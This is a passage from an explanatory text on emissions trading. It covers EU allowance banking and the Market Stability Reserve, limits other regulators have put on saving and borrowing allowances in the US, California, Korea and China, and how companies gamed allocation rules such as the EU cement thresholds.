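Once unused allowances stopped expiring, companies in the EU system built up a far larger surplus than in the first period. Dubois, Sahuc and Vermandel (2025), in *A General Equilibrium Approach to Carbon Permit Banking*, put the surplus at almost 2.1 billion allowances at its peak in 2013, roughly what the installations emitted in a year. They report that the price of an allowance fell from about €20 in 2008 to €4.30 in 2013.

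Much of the surplus came from the recession that began in 2008. Factories and power stations produced less and needed fewer allowances, but governments had already fixed the number they would issue.

Offset credits added to the surplus because companies could hand over credits for emission cuts outside the EU, some of them dubious, instead of allowances. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) puts the number handed over for 2008–2012 at about 1.1 billion. Each credit left a company with an allowance it would otherwise have used. Companies carried 1.75 billion saved allowances into 2013, so with the same emissions and no credits they would have carried about 650 million.

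Dubois and colleagues also blame the generous caps of the system's first years. Those caps can explain little of the 2013 surplus, because the allowances from 2005–2007 had expired by then.

A surplus of a few per cent had made allowances almost worthless by the end of 2007. In 2013 the surplus equalled a whole year's emissions, but the price was still €4.30 because holders expected to need or sell their allowances later. A buyer who wanted a return of 10% a year would pay €4.30 for an allowance they expected to be worth about €11 in ten years. The price in 2022 was about €81, a return of 38% a year since 2013. Few traders can therefore have counted on the reforms that followed.

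The surplus may not have been a problem, since the total number of allowances was still fixed and a low price could simply mean that companies expected to meet the cap cheaply. The Commission argues that a lasting surplus makes the price too low to encourage the investment needed for the EU's climate targets. This would be true if companies looked only a few years ahead and ignored how tight the cap would become. Otherwise, the low price was a reason to intervene only if the EU wanted a tighter cap than the one it had legislated. The EU first changed when it sold allowances and later reduced their number.

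### Delayed auctions

From 2014 to 2016 the Commission withheld 900 million allowances from auction, planning to sell them in 2019 and 2020. This policy, known as backloading, left the total number of allowances unchanged. Companies already held far more than they needed, so they could use their surplus while they waited. As in Schennach's model, the auction schedule should matter little if firms always have enough allowances. Dubois and colleagues' price series is consistent with this. An allowance cost €5.90 in 2014, €7.60 in 2015 and €5.20 in 2016.

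The EU never sold the 900 million allowances as planned. In 2015 it decided to put them into a new reserve.

More recently it has instead brought auctions forward to help pay for REPowerEU, its plan to stop depending on Russian fossil fuels. FXStreet's *EU carbon surplus rises 3% on RePowerEU supply* (2025) quotes a Commerzbank analyst who attributes the growth of the surplus in 2024 mainly to these early sales. Bringing auctions forward is much like borrowing allowances from future years, which companies may not do.

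### How the Market Stability Reserve works

The EU agreed on the Market Stability Reserve in 2015, and it has operated since 2019. Allowances cost well under €10 in 2015, according to Budín's *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn* (2026). Each year the Commission counts the surplus and uses a fixed rule to decide whether to auction fewer or more allowances. The reserve does not take allowances from companies' accounts.

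The Commission calls the surplus the "total number of allowances in circulation". To calculate it, the Commission adds up everything companies could have used since 2008 and subtracts their emissions. The count for the end of 2025 starts with the unused allowances carried over from 2012.

| | Millions |
|---|---|
| Allowances saved by the end of 2012 | 1,749.5 |
| Free allowances, 2013–2025 | 9,229.7 |
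| Allowances auctioned, 2013–2025 | 8,779.4 |
| Allowances sold to fund clean technology (the NER300 programme) | 300.0 |
| Offset credits used, 2013–2020 | 497.2 |
| Allowances that countries used towards other climate targets | 37.0 |
| Emissions, 2013–2025 | −19,568.6 |
| Allowances that holders gave up voluntarily | −0.7 |
| **Surplus at the end of 2025** | **1,023.5** |

Allowances in the reserve do not count, because no company can use them. Aviation and shipping enter the calculation only from 2024.

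| Surplus at the end of the year | What the Commission does over 12 months from the following September |
|---|---|
| More than 1,096 million | Puts 24% of the surplus into the reserve |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Puts everything above 833 million into the reserve |
| 400 to 833 million | Nothing |
| Less than 400 million | Auctions 100 million from the reserve |

The middle range leaves companies with a working stock of allowances. Power companies in particular sell electricity years ahead and buy allowances at the same time to fix their costs. The 833 million threshold comes from the original rule, under which the Commission withheld 12% of the surplus, but only if that came to at least 100 million allowances. The EU later doubled the rate to 24%, and a 2023 decision keeps it there until the end of 2030 (European Parliament, 2023).

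For a while, when the surplus was close to 833 million allowances, a difference of one allowance could decide whether the Commission withheld about 200 million or none. The rule in the second row of the table removes this jump. At 1,096 million, 24% of the surplus and the excess over 833 million are both about 263 million, so the withdrawal does not jump there either.

At the end of 2024 the surplus was 1,148.0 million, and 24% of that is 275.5 million. At the end of 2025 it was 1,023.5 million, below 1,096 million for the first time according to Carbon Pulse's *EU’s Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026). The Commission is therefore withholding

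1,023.5 − 833 = 190.5 million

allowances between September 2026 and August 2027. Under the 24% rule it would have withheld 245.6 million.

The reserve responds slowly. If a recession had begun in January 2026, it would have affected the count for the end of 2026, which the Commission publishes in mid-2027, and auctions would have changed only from September 2027.

### Cancelling allowances

As first designed, the reserve was a larger and automatic version of backloading, because every allowance that went in could eventually come out. The EU changed this in a 2018 law. From 2023 it would cancel any allowances in the reserve beyond a limit, which it first set at the number auctioned in the previous year. The European Parliament gives a fixed limit of 400 million from 2024. (This limit concerns the reserve's contents. The 400 million in the table concerns the surplus held by companies.)

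By the end of 2024 the EU had cancelled 3.2 billion allowances, according to the Commission's announcement in WAM's *EU reinforces stability, predictability of its carbon market* (2026). This is more than the total surplus in 2013. The Market Stability Reserve had taken in a large part of the surplus each year, and the 900 million backloaded allowances had gone directly into it.

The allowance price rose from €5.80 in 2017 to €15.50 in 2018 and €24.70 in 2019. Much of the rise came before the reserve began taking in allowances, as would be expected if traders thought allowances would become scarcer. When the pandemic cut emissions in 2020, the price in Dubois and colleagues' series barely changed, whereas it had fallen by a third between 2008 and 2009. The two recessions were very different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with traders expecting the reserve to absorb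 part of any new surplus.

### Extra cuts by one country

Suppose Germany closes a coal power station that emits 10 million tonnes a year. Its owner sells the 10 million allowances it no longer needs. The price falls slightly, so other companies cut their emissions a little less or save the allowances for later. Under a fixed cap with unlimited banking, someone eventually emits all 10 million tonnes, and the closure changes only where and when the emissions occur. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pressing down on one part of a waterbed raises another.

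A government can prevent this by cancelling the matching allowances. The Commission's notice records that Germany has withheld 514,000 allowances from auction because of plant closures, a tiny number compared with the 19.6 billion tonnes emitted under the system since 2013.

The cancellation rule does part of this automatically, as the economist Grischa Perino pointed out in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed* (2018). If the allowances freed by the closure stay in companies' accounts, the surplus is 10 million larger. While the surplus is above 1,096 million, the Commission withholds 24% of those 10 million in the next round, 24% of the remainder a year later, and so on. After n rounds, the share that has gone into the reserve is

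1 − 0.76ⁿ

The reserve takes in 24% of the freed allowances after one round, 56% after three and 75% after five. If the reserve is already above its limit, the EU cancels one allowance for each one added, so after five rounds the closure has reduced total emissions by about 7.5 million tonnes. When the surplus is between 833 and 1,096 million, the Commission withholds everything above 833 million, so all 10 million allowances go into the reserve in a single round. The effect is temporary because withdrawals stop once the surplus falls below 833 million, and a cut made after that again only frees allowances for others.

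The calculation assumes that nobody uses the freed allowances in the meantime. Knut Einar Rosendahl objected to this assumption in *EU ETS and the waterbed effect* (2019). The closure lowers the price straight away, so other companies emit more in the meantime, and fewer than 10 million allowances remain to enter the reserve.

### Announcing future cuts

The same price effect can raise total emissions as well as weaken a national policy. Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2021) showed in *An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox* that announcing a cut far in advance can have this result.

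If Germany announces today that it will close the power station in 2038, companies expect allowances to be less scarce then, so the price falls now. They emit more and save fewer allowances before the closure. The surplus shrinks, so the Commission withholds fewer allowances and the EU cancels fewer. By 2038 the reserve has probably stopped taking in allowances, so those freed by the closure stay in circulation. The cap ends up larger than it would have been without the closure.

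The earlier two-year example shows the size of each step. In that example, an industry would emit 100 tons a year without a cap, and the price equals the number of tons abated. The government again plans to issue 80 allowances in the first year and 40 in the second, but it now cancels one of the second year's allowances for every four that companies save from the first. This time there is no interest, so companies save until the price is the same in both years. The government can then also close a plant that emits ten tons a year.

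| | Price | Allowances saved | Allowances cancelled | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No closure | 42.9 | 22.9 | 5.7 | 114.3 |
| Plant closes for the first year only | 38.6 | 28.6 | 7.1 | 112.9 |
| Plant closes for the second year only, announced in advance | 37.1 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 115.7 |

The early closure removes ten tons but lowers total emissions by only 1.4. The lower price leads other companies to emit 4.3 tons more in the first year, so they save only 5.7 extra allowances, and the government cancels a quarter of those. The later closure also removes ten tons, but total emissions rise by 1.4. If the plant closes for both years, the two effects offset each other and the total stays at 114.3, though this exact balance is specific to the example. If the later closure is a surprise, companies cannot adjust their saving, and total emissions do not change.

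The effects could be considerably stronger under the present rules, because the surplus is now in the range where each additional saved allowance makes the Commission withdraw one more allowance instead of a quarter of one. If the government in the example cancelled every additional saved allowance, the early closure would lower total emissions by the full ten tons, and the announced later closure would raise them by ten tons.

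One reply is that companies may not look so far ahead. In *Emissions trading with rolling horizons* (2021), Quemin and Trotignon found that a model in which firms plan over a limited number of years fits past EU allowance prices and the number of allowances firms saved better than a model with unlimited foresight. Companies that plan ten years ahead would not cut their savings of allowances now in response to a closure fifteen years away. The paradox also requires companies to believe that the closure will happen and that the reserve's rules will stay the same until then. The EU has changed those rules repeatedly. A government can also guard against the paradox by announcing, along with the closure, that it will cancel a matching number of allowances.

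These replies limit the damage but do not fix the rule, because the reserve responds in the same way whether a surplus is large because companies have cut emissions more than expected or because they expect allowances to be scarce later. The allowance price distinguishes the two cases, since it falls in the first and rises in the second. If the EU issued fewer allowances when the price was low, news of a future closure would tighten the cap instead of loosening it. *Overlapping Climate Policies*, a later paper by Perino, Robert Ritz and Arthur van Benthem, reaches the compatible conclusion that a national policy can lower or raise total emissions depending on its design and timing.

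### A model of the whole economy

Announcing a tighter cap has the opposite effect to announcing a coal closure. Companies expect higher prices, so they immediately emit less and save more allowances. Dubois and colleagues found this in a model of the European economy in which firms can save allowances but not borrow them, and households decide how much to work, consume and invest. They estimated the model from monthly EU data and used it to simulate the 2023 reform, which sped up the cap's decline to its present rate.

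In the simulation, the reform raises the carbon price by 40–50% and makes companies use up their saved allowances faster after 2033. It lowers GDP by about 0.4% more on average by 2060 than the earlier cap would have. Dubois and colleagues also simulated the Market Stability Reserve, which slows the growth of companies' saved allowances and cuts emissions sooner. The economy then reaches net zero before 2050 without a further loss of GDP.

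Without banking, prices and output in the model fluctuated too much, because firms had no stock of allowances to draw on when conditions changed. Emissions in this version of the model also reached net zero by 2040, when the supply of new allowances runs out. With banking, companies can keep emitting for years after that by using saved allowances, so a forecast based only on the yearly cap would be very wrong.

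These results are less informative about whether the reserve was needed, because firms in the model act on expectations about the whole future. The main justification for the reserve is that real companies do not look far enough ahead. Dubois and colleagues also leave out climate damage, so they measure the policies' costs but not whether the policies are worthwhile.

### The reserve and the 2026 review

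At the end of 2025 the surplus was 11% smaller than a year earlier and about half its size in 2013. Emissions from power stations and industry have roughly halved since 2005. The EU's border levy indicates the current allowance price, because importers pay a rate based on the average price at allowance auctions. The trade site SteelOrbis, which published Kefeli's *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold* (2026), gives that rate as €82.32 for the third quarter of 2026.

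Politicians now worry more about a shortage than a surplus. On 1 April 2026 the Commission proposed keeping allowances as a buffer instead of cancelling them. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* links the proposal to EU leaders' concern about energy prices. EUROMETAL's *The EU has reached a provisional agreement on changes to the ETS* (2026) describes the change as preparation for a tight market after the mid-2030s.

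On 20 October negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to keep cancellation but raise the reserve's limit from 400 million to 700 million allowances. The Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Adnkronos' *Ets, l'Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*. The member states still had to adopt it formally.

The reserve held 400 million allowances on 1 January 2026. The Commission's notices imply that it will add about 184 million by the end of August and another 63 million by the end of December, for a total of 647 million. At the start of 2027, the EU would cancel 247 million of these under the old limit, but none if the new, higher limit is in force by then.

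For now, then, extra national cuts add to a stock of allowances that the EU may later sell. At the current rate, the reserve would pass 700 million allowances in spring 2027, and the EU would then cancel the excess unless the rules change again. But S&P Global reports an expectation that companies' surplus will fall below 833 million by 2028, which would end the withdrawals on which Perino's argument depends. Sandbag, a climate think tank, is less convinced that allowances will be scarce. Its modelling, cited by S&P Global, suggests that the market already contains a substantial surplus even for a cap that reaches zero by 2039.

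A wider reform, which the Commission proposed on 17 July 2026, would change both the cap and the reserve. According to ICAP, the cap would fall each year by 3.7% of the base in 2031–2035 and by 1.7% from 2036, compared with 4.4% under current rules. The EU would then keep issuing allowances into the 2040s. The Commission says companies could also use 250 million tonnes of permanent carbon removals. Enerdata, a consultancy, calculates that these removals would reduce the effective fall in 2036–2040 to about 1.2% a year.

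OPIS's *EU ETS Proposal Softens Carbon Cap Cuts* reports that from 2028 the reserve would take in 12% of the surplus instead of 24%, and that its thresholds would fall by 4% a year from 2029 as the market shrinks. If the surplus stays large enough for the percentage rule to apply, five rounds at 12% would move 47% of an extra saved allowance into the reserve, compared with 75% at 24%.

The looser cap probably matters more for total emissions. WWF and other analysts expect it to add about 2 billion tonnes, according to Dwyer's (2026) *Q&A* for the climate news site Carbon Brief. That is nearly two-thirds of the emissions cut the EU had gained by cancelling 3.2 billion allowances. If companies expect the looser cap to become law, they have less reason to save allowances now, and emissions could rise years before 2031.

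At the end of November 2026 the outcome was still undecided. Dekarbo update's *Reforma emisních povolenek se komplikuje* reports that the Parliament's industry committee had failed to agree on how fast the cap should fall, and that the environment committee had postponed its vote to 7 December. The member states' environment ministers were due to meet on 11 December. According to Європейська правда's *У ЄС планують у грудні досягти згоди щодо викидів вуглецю* (2026), a compromise text from the Irish government, which was chairing the talks, left the ministers to decide the date for zero industrial emissions.

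## Limits that regulators put on saving and borrowing

The EU's Market Stability Reserve changes the number of new allowances at auction without changing the allowances companies have saved. Other regulators have limited saving directly, by halving the value of some saved allowances, cancelling some of them, or capping how many a company may hold. Where they allow borrowing at all, they mostly limit it to the next year's allowances.

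### Flow control in the nitrogen oxide market

The northeastern states that opened a nitrogen oxide market in 1999 worried that companies would be most likely to use saved allowances in hot summers, when emissions did the most harm. Air conditioning raises demand for electricity in hot weather, so power stations run harder just when ozone forms most easily. EPA's *Progressive Flow Control in the OTC NOx Budget Program* (2004) describes the fear that a growing bank of allowances could let companies far exceed the programme's cap, or "budget", in a single summer.

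The states still wanted companies to save some allowances. If a nuclear power station shuts down unexpectedly, plants that burn coal, oil or gas have to replace its electricity, and they emit more. The states estimated how much extra generation this might require and set a threshold at 10% of the yearly budget. Below it, companies could use all their saved allowances at full value. Above it, a rule called progressive flow control applied. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Banking* section gives the formula for the larger programme that replaced the northeastern one in 2003:

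flow control ratio = 0.10 × yearly budget / total bank

A company could use this share of its saved allowances at one per ton of emissions, but had to give up two per ton when it used the rest.

In EPA's example, the budget is 300,000 tons and companies have saved 35,000 allowances. The ratio is 30,000/35,000, or 0.86. A company with 1,000 saved allowances can use 860 at full value and 140 at half value, so together they cover 930 tons. The table extends the example to banks of other sizes.

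| Total bank | Ratio | Tons that 1,000 saved allowances cover | Tons that the whole bank covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 35,000 | 0.86 | 930 | 32,500 |
| 60,000 | 0.50 | 750 | 45,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.30 | 650 | 65,000 |

The values in the last column keep growing, so flow control discourages heavy use of the bank without setting a maximum. One company's saving also reduces how much the other companies' saved allowances can cover, because a larger bank lowers the ratio for all companies. When the bank stands at 100,000, a company that saves one more allowance can cover about 0.65 tons with it, but the whole bank covers only 0.5 tons more. The other companies' saved allowances therefore cover about 0.15 tons less.

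The bank grew every year, from 43,585 allowances after the first season to 94,163 after the fourth, and the ratio fell from 50% in 2000 to 27% in 2002. If companies had used the whole bank in 2002, it would have covered about 50,000 tons, nearly a quarter of the yearly budget, compared with 78,746 tons without flow control. But emissions stayed below the budget in every season. EPA does not attribute this to flow control, because too much else was changing at the time.

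Although new allowances alone would have covered all emissions, companies used 26,505 allowances at the two-for-one rate between 2000 and 2002. About 90% of these were due to expire, so using them at half value was better than losing them. The programme was about to end, and its successor would give companies nothing for the first year's allowances or for some held in Pennsylvania and Maryland.

The remaining 2,600 or so look like mistakes. A saved allowance sold for $150–250 less than a current one. If a current allowance cost $1,000, a company could sell two saved ones for at least $1,500, buy one current allowance and keep at least $500. Instead, some companies gave up two saved allowances to cover one ton. EPA suspects that many thought the trade wasn't worth the trouble, since the typical transaction involved only six allowances. Industrial plants, whose owners mostly had just one plant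 in the programme, produced about 6% of the emissions but accounted for a quarter of these allowances. Only seven of the 39 plants were involved, though, so this is weak evidence that the rule hurt small companies.

A more serious objection is that flow control works by the season, while smog forms on particular days. On a very hot day a power station runs at full output whatever the ratio is. The federal ozone standard uses an eight-hour average, so a region can break it in a summer when total emissions are low. Peak daily emissions fell by nearly 30% between 1997–1998 and 2002, but EPA attributes most of the reductions to pollution controls at coal plants that run all the time. EPA (2009) mentions an alternative called smarter trading, which would vary the price of allowances with forecasts of weather and atmospheric chemistry. This would target the harmful days directly, but it would make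 the market much more complicated.

Flow control ended after the 2008 season, when the ratio was 0.22 and EPA deducted only 1,329 extra allowances. The next programme, under the Clean Air Interstate Rule, took over 275,367 saved allowances and let companies use them one for one, with no time limit. Under the old formula and the new cap of 580,000 tons, those allowances would have covered only about 167,000 tons. Companies that had saved despite the risk of a discount therefore gained unexpectedly.

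### The Good Neighbor Plan's shrinking bank

In 2023 EPA adopted a stricter rule for saved allowances as part of the Good Neighbor Plan, which limits nitrogen oxides that drift across state borders. According to *Air Transport Rules*, a page from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, the plan covered power plants and industrial sources in 23 states. Power plants could still trade allowances, but EPA would adjust the states' budgets over time and recalibrate the bank of saved allowances every year. The plan also included backstop limits on plants' emission rates, which in the proposed version were daily limits for most coal-fired units. Daily limits would have answered the objection that a seasonal rule does little on the worst days.

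Under recalibration, EPA adds up all the saved allowances after companies have covered their emissions. If the total is above a ceiling, EPA reduces every account in the same proportion until the total equals the ceiling (EPA, 2024). The plan set the ceiling at 21% of the states' combined budgets until 2029 and 10.5% from 2030.

With a combined budget of 100,000 tons, the ceiling is 21,000 allowances. If companies have saved 30,000 allowances, each company keeps 70% of its savings, so one with 1,000 loses 300. If they have saved 60,000, each keeps 35%. The bank can never cover more than 21,000 tons of the next season's emissions, whereas under flow control a bank of 60,000 allowances would cover 35,000 tons.

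This protects downwind air better, but it gives companies less reason to cut emissions early. Suppose companies require a return of 10% and expect to keep 70% of the allowances they save. Saving an allowance is then worthwhile only if they expect the price to rise by at least 57%, because 1.1/0.7 is 1.57. Once the bank is above the ceiling, saving another allowance increases its owner's share of the total that survives but not the total itself.

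EPA has had little chance to find out how companies respond. Federal courts blocked its rejection of several states' own plans, and EPA suspended the Good Neighbor Plan's requirements in 12 states from the plan's first season in 2023. In April 2024 EPA was publishing information for that year's recalibration, but two months later the Supreme Court suspended enforcement while the legal challenge continued. The Court thought EPA had probably failed to explain whether the required controls would still be cost-effective if some states left the programme. EPA then suspended the plan nationwide.

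The second Trump administration announced in March 2025 that it would roll the plan back, and the appeals court put the case on hold. In January 2026 EPA's *Interstate Transport Plan Review for the 2015 Ozone NAAQS* (2026) proposed to approve the eight states' own plans for ozone pollution that crosses their borders, including those of Alabama, Kentucky and Nevada. AP's *EPA plan would begin rolling back ‘good neighbor’ rule on downwind pollution* (2026) reports that the agency intends to address the remaining states separately. Harvard EELP lists no final repeal among events up to July 2026, so the shrinking rule still existed but was suspended.

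### California's holding limits

California's carbon market lets companies save allowances indefinitely but limits how many each may hold. The state wanted to stop any trader from buying so many allowances that it could dictate the price to companies short of them. ICAP notes that a holding limit also indirectly restricts saving.

For current and past years' allowances, the limit in millions is

0.1 × 25 + 0.025 × (yearly budget − 25)

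If the yearly budget is 225 million allowances, a company may hold 2.5 + 5 = 7.5 million. Companies under common ownership share one limit. Allowances that a company sets aside to cover its own emissions are exempt up to a set amount, because otherwise the largest emitters could not comply.

The limit prevents one company from dominating the market, but it does not cap the total bank. With a limit of 7.5 million, 100 unrelated companies could hold 750 million allowances, more than three years' budget. California can accept a large bank more easily than the northeastern states could, because carbon dioxide does nearly the same harm whenever it is emitted.

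### The Los Angeles price spike

The Los Angeles market, the Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM), did not allow saving. Each permit was valid for one year. The regulator split companies between two overlapping cycles, January to December and July to June, so that they would not all have to buy or sell at the same deadline. A plant could use permits from either cycle if they were valid when it emitted the pollution.

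The overlap gave plants a little flexibility. A plant that had emitted too much in spring 2000 could cover its autumn emissions with permits from the July cycle, which left more of its January permits for the spring. But this only moved the shortage into the following months, and no permit from 1999 could be used after June 2000.

Until 2000 the ban on saving seemed to do little harm. Schmalensee and Stavins report that initial allocations were 40–60% higher than actual emissions, and that a permit for a ton of nitrogen oxides cost between $500 and $1,000. But the cap was falling by 8.3% a year. During California's electricity crisis of 2000–2001, some other sources of electricity became unavailable, so power stations in the Los Angeles market generated far more, and their emissions exceeded their permits. The price rose to more than $60,000 a ton.

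The regulator temporarily took the affected power stations out of the market. It charged them $7.50 for each pound of excess emissions, or $15,000 a ton, and required them to install pollution controls. Allowance prices were back below $2,000 by 2002, and all the stations had rejoined by 2007.

Schmalensee and Stavins partly blame the lack of saved permits. Each year's unused permits could have covered about half a year's emissions. The ban on saving also failed to keep pollution down when permits ran short, because the power stations exceeded their permits anyway and the regulator had to suspend the rules for them.

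However, unlimited saving would have made the falling cap ineffective for a long time, because six years of such surpluses would have added up to about three years' emissions. Companies would probably have saved even more, since unused permits would have been worth keeping. A limited bank, like the one the northeastern states allowed at full value, would have provided some protection in the crisis without undoing the cap.

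### Borrowing from next year in the EU

Lappi notes in *Emissions trading, non-compliance and bankable permits* that a company in the EU system can't use allowances from a later trading period, but can borrow from the next year's free allocation within the same period. Companies could do this because governments used to issue each year's free allowances by the end of February, before the 30 April deadline for covering the previous year's emissions. They could then use the new allowances for the old emissions.

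Suppose a factory receives 100 allowances a year and emits 105 tonnes. It covers the first year's shortfall with five of its second-year allowances. This leaves 95 for the second year, so it is ten short and takes ten from the third year. It can continue this way without buying any allowances, but its debt grows by five a year. By the end of an eight-year trading period, such as 2013–2020, it would be 40 allowances short. It would then have to buy them, because companies could not use allowances from the 2021–2030 period for emissions in 2020.

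In 2023 the EU moved the deadline for surrendering allowances to 30 September and the date for issuing free ones to 30 June, starting in 2024. Companies still receive each year's free allowances before they must cover the previous year's emissions, so they can still borrow, and the gap between the two dates is now three months instead of two. The later deadline also helps power companies, which buy most of their allowances, because governments have held about nine months of the year's auctions by the end of September, compared with about four by the old deadline at the end of April.

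This kind of borrowing carries little risk for the regulator because it issues the new allowances before the company uses them, so the company never owes more than it already holds. The company uses up some of the allowances meant to cover its current year's emissions and must replace them within 12 months, by borrowing again or by buying. The debt becomes dangerous only if a company renews it for many years, or if many companies have to repay at the end of the same period.

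### South Korea and China

South Korea and China allow both saving and borrowing within limits. Unlike flow control, their limits on saving are meant to encourage companies to sell spare allowances. In the Korean system's early years, many companies kept their spare allowances in case they needed them later, and companies with a shortage struggled to find sellers. The government responded by tying the number of allowances a company could save to the number it had sold. China later adopted a similar rule.

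| | Saving | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Up to a multiple of the company's net sales; the government has changed the multiple several times | From the next year within the same trading phase, up to a percentage of the company's obligation |
| China | Into 2025, up to 10,000 allowances plus 1.5 times net sales in 2024 and 2025 | For 2021–2022, companies short by at least 10% could borrow up to half of the shortfall from 2023 |

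If a company may save *m* allowances for each one it sells, it has to sell at least 1/(1 + *m*) of its surplus to keep the rest. It must sell half if *m* is 1, and a third if *m* is 2. China sets *m* at 1.5 but lets a company keep its first 10,000 surplus allowances without selling any, so the company must sell 40% of its surplus above 10,000. Small companies can therefore often keep their whole surplus.

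These rules bring more allowances to market but do not reduce the total number, because buyers can use the allowances that sellers could not keep. They can also lower the price, since companies have to sell even when few others need allowances. If the price falls far enough, companies have less reason to cut emissions and build up a surplus. The Korean government later loosened its limit.

China's borrowing rule helped the companies with the largest shortages, which are also the most likely to be short again the next year. South Korea instead introduced a limit that falls for companies that have borrowed before. Each year, the limit drops by half the share the company borrowed the year before. If a company could borrow 15% of its obligation and borrowed 10%, its next limit is 10%. If it then borrows the full 10%, the limit after that is 5%. A company can therefore get through one bad year,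 but unlike the factory in the EU example, it cannot put off its cuts indefinitely.

### Default and Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto

A plant that emits more than its allowances cover has in effect borrowed without permission. Under the nitrogen oxide programme, EPA automatically deducted three of the plant's allowances for the following year for each one it was missing. In 2008 only two of 2,568 units were short, by 63 tons in total, and EPA deducted 189 allowances from their 2009 allocations. Because EPA controlled the accounts, it could always collect the allowances it was owed from a plant that stayed in business.

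The Kyoto Protocol used the same idea for countries. It gave most industrialised countries an emissions limit for 2008–2012. For each ton a country emitted above its limit, it would lose 1.3 tons from its limit for the next period. Over five years, this is equivalent to an interest rate of about 5.4% a year, similar to the interest that Kling and Rubin proposed for borrowed allowances. The country would also lose the right to sell allowances to other countries, but this would have little effect on a country with none to spare.

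But no one could make a country accept a limit for the next period. It could demand a looser limit to make up for the deduction, or refuse any limit, which would leave nothing to deduct from.

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level but was far above that. In December 2011 its government announced that it would withdraw from the protocol, and said that buying enough credits to comply would cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before anyone had calculated Canada's final balance, so Canada never formally owed the 1.3 tons. A higher penalty rate would only have given Canada a stronger reason to leave.

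Companies cannot leave a national programme so easily, but they can go bankrupt or hide their emissions. Lappi studied hidden emissions in a model where firms can save and borrow freely and report their own emissions, and a regulator audits some of them. A firm reports truthfully as long as the expected penalty for hiding a tonne is at least the price of an allowance. If the chance of an audit is 30% and the fine is €100 per tonne, the expected penalty is €30. But the allowance price rises at the rate of interest, following Hotelling's rule. If it starts at €20 and rises by 5% a year, it passes €30 in the ninth year.

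From then on the firm hides some of its emissions, and it hides more each year as the price rises, until it reports none. A penalty that seems to work for years can therefore fail just when companies that have postponed their cuts would need to make them. Regulators could raise the fine along with the allowance price, but it may still be too low if firms think audits are rare.

### Pressure to forgive

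Companies that have borrowed allowances can lobby to make repayment cheaper instead of defaulting. Suppose they owe ten million allowances and the price is €50, so repayment would cost €500 million. If they persuade the government to loosen the cap and the price falls to €25, repayment would cost €250 million. If the government abolishes the programme, they would owe nothing. Companies with saved allowances have the opposite interest, because a tighter cap makes their savings more valuable, so a regulator that allows saving but not borrowing gains some support in industry for a tight cap.

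The regulator may also be unable to insist on repayment. If a large power company owes more allowances than it can afford to buy, forcing it to repay them could bankrupt it or cause blackouts. The Los Angeles regulator faced a similar problem in 2001, although its market had no formal borrowing from later years. It let power stations pay a fee instead of finding permits. Companies that expect such leniency have more reason to borrow, and leniency becomes harder to refuse as more of them do.

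ICAP suggests requiring companies to show their allowance debts on their balance sheets, where shareholders can see them. This makes a hidden default less likely but does not stop companies from lobbying to change the law. Small, short-lived debts like those in the EU and South Korea protect better, because a company that owes a few per cent of one year's emissions gains little from such a change.

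## How emissions trading has been gamed

Companies can profit from existing rules without lobbying to loosen them, and many of the best-documented cases were legal. Some companies made unwanted cement ingredients to qualify for free allowances. Others joined a programme because it offered them more allowances than they needed, or produced extra waste gas so that they could sell credits for destroying it. Other cases were crimes, some of which raised emissions while others only transferred money.

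### Cement plants and the 50% threshold

From 2013 the EU based a cement plant's free allowances on its past output of clinker, the intermediate product whose manufacture causes most of cement's emissions. To stop plants from collecting allowances for clinker they no longer made, it added thresholds for output. A plant that made at least half its historical output in one year got its full allocation the next year. A plant that made 25% to 50% got half, one that made 10% to 25% got a quarter, and one that made less than 10% got nothing.

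*EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a plant that used to make 1 million tonnes of clinker a year and would now make only 400,000. Its full allocation for 2013 is about 722,000 allowances, but at 400,000 tonnes it would get only half, or 361,000. If it makes another 100,000 tonnes, it reaches the threshold for the full allocation and gets the other 361,000. The extra clinker emits 80,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, leaving a gain of 281,000 allowances, worth about €2.25 million at €8 each. The plant would therefore profit from the extra production even if it lost up to €22 on each extra tonne of clinker.

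Branger and colleagues estimated what 246 cement plants would have produced in 2012 if they hadn't needed to pass output thresholds to keep their allowances. In the countries where demand for cement had fallen most, they estimated that 50 of the 117 plants would have produced too little to keep all their allowances, but only 20 actually lost any. Many plants ended the year just above a threshold. One Greek company raised one plant's emissions from 34% to 49% of their historical level, enough to pass the output threshold, while it cut a second plant's from 77% to 66% and stopped production at a third.

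Across the EU, the thresholds led companies to make an extra 6.4 million tonnes of clinker, 5% of total output, and emit 5.8 million more tonnes of carbon dioxide. Companies exported some of the clinker and mixed some into cement in place of slag and fly ash, which are cheaper and cleaner. The emissions figure is uncertain (the 95% range is 2.2 to 9.1 million tonnes) because it depends on a model of what plants would have done in a deep slump. But cement executives had described the practice in interviews.

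| Rule | Free allowances for cement plants in 2013, millions |
|---|---|
| No thresholds | 144.5 |
| Thresholds, if no plant had adjusted its output | 123.2 |
| Thresholds, as plants actually responded | 138.1 |
| Allowances in proportion to output | 98.2 |

The gaming therefore won companies about 15 million allowances and undid most of the saving the thresholds should have produced. Branger and colleagues suggest allocating allowances in proportion to recent output. An extra tonne of clinker would then earn about 0.72 allowances, but the plant in the example needs 0.8 to cover the emissions from making it, so it would have no reason to make clinker that nobody wants. However, the total number of free allowances would no longer be capped, and cement prices would reflect less of the cost of carbon, giving builders less reason to use other materials.

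Since 2021 the EU has adjusted a plant's free allowances when its average output over two years differs from the historical level by more than 15%. Allowances still jump at that threshold, but by much less than half the allocation.

### Plants that chose to join

During the Acid Rain Program's first phase, owners of the large, dirty units it covered could also bring in units that the law did not cover until 2000. This was meant to save money by letting owners cut emissions at the added units when that cost less than cutting them at the units already covered. EPA gave each added unit allowances based on its past emissions.

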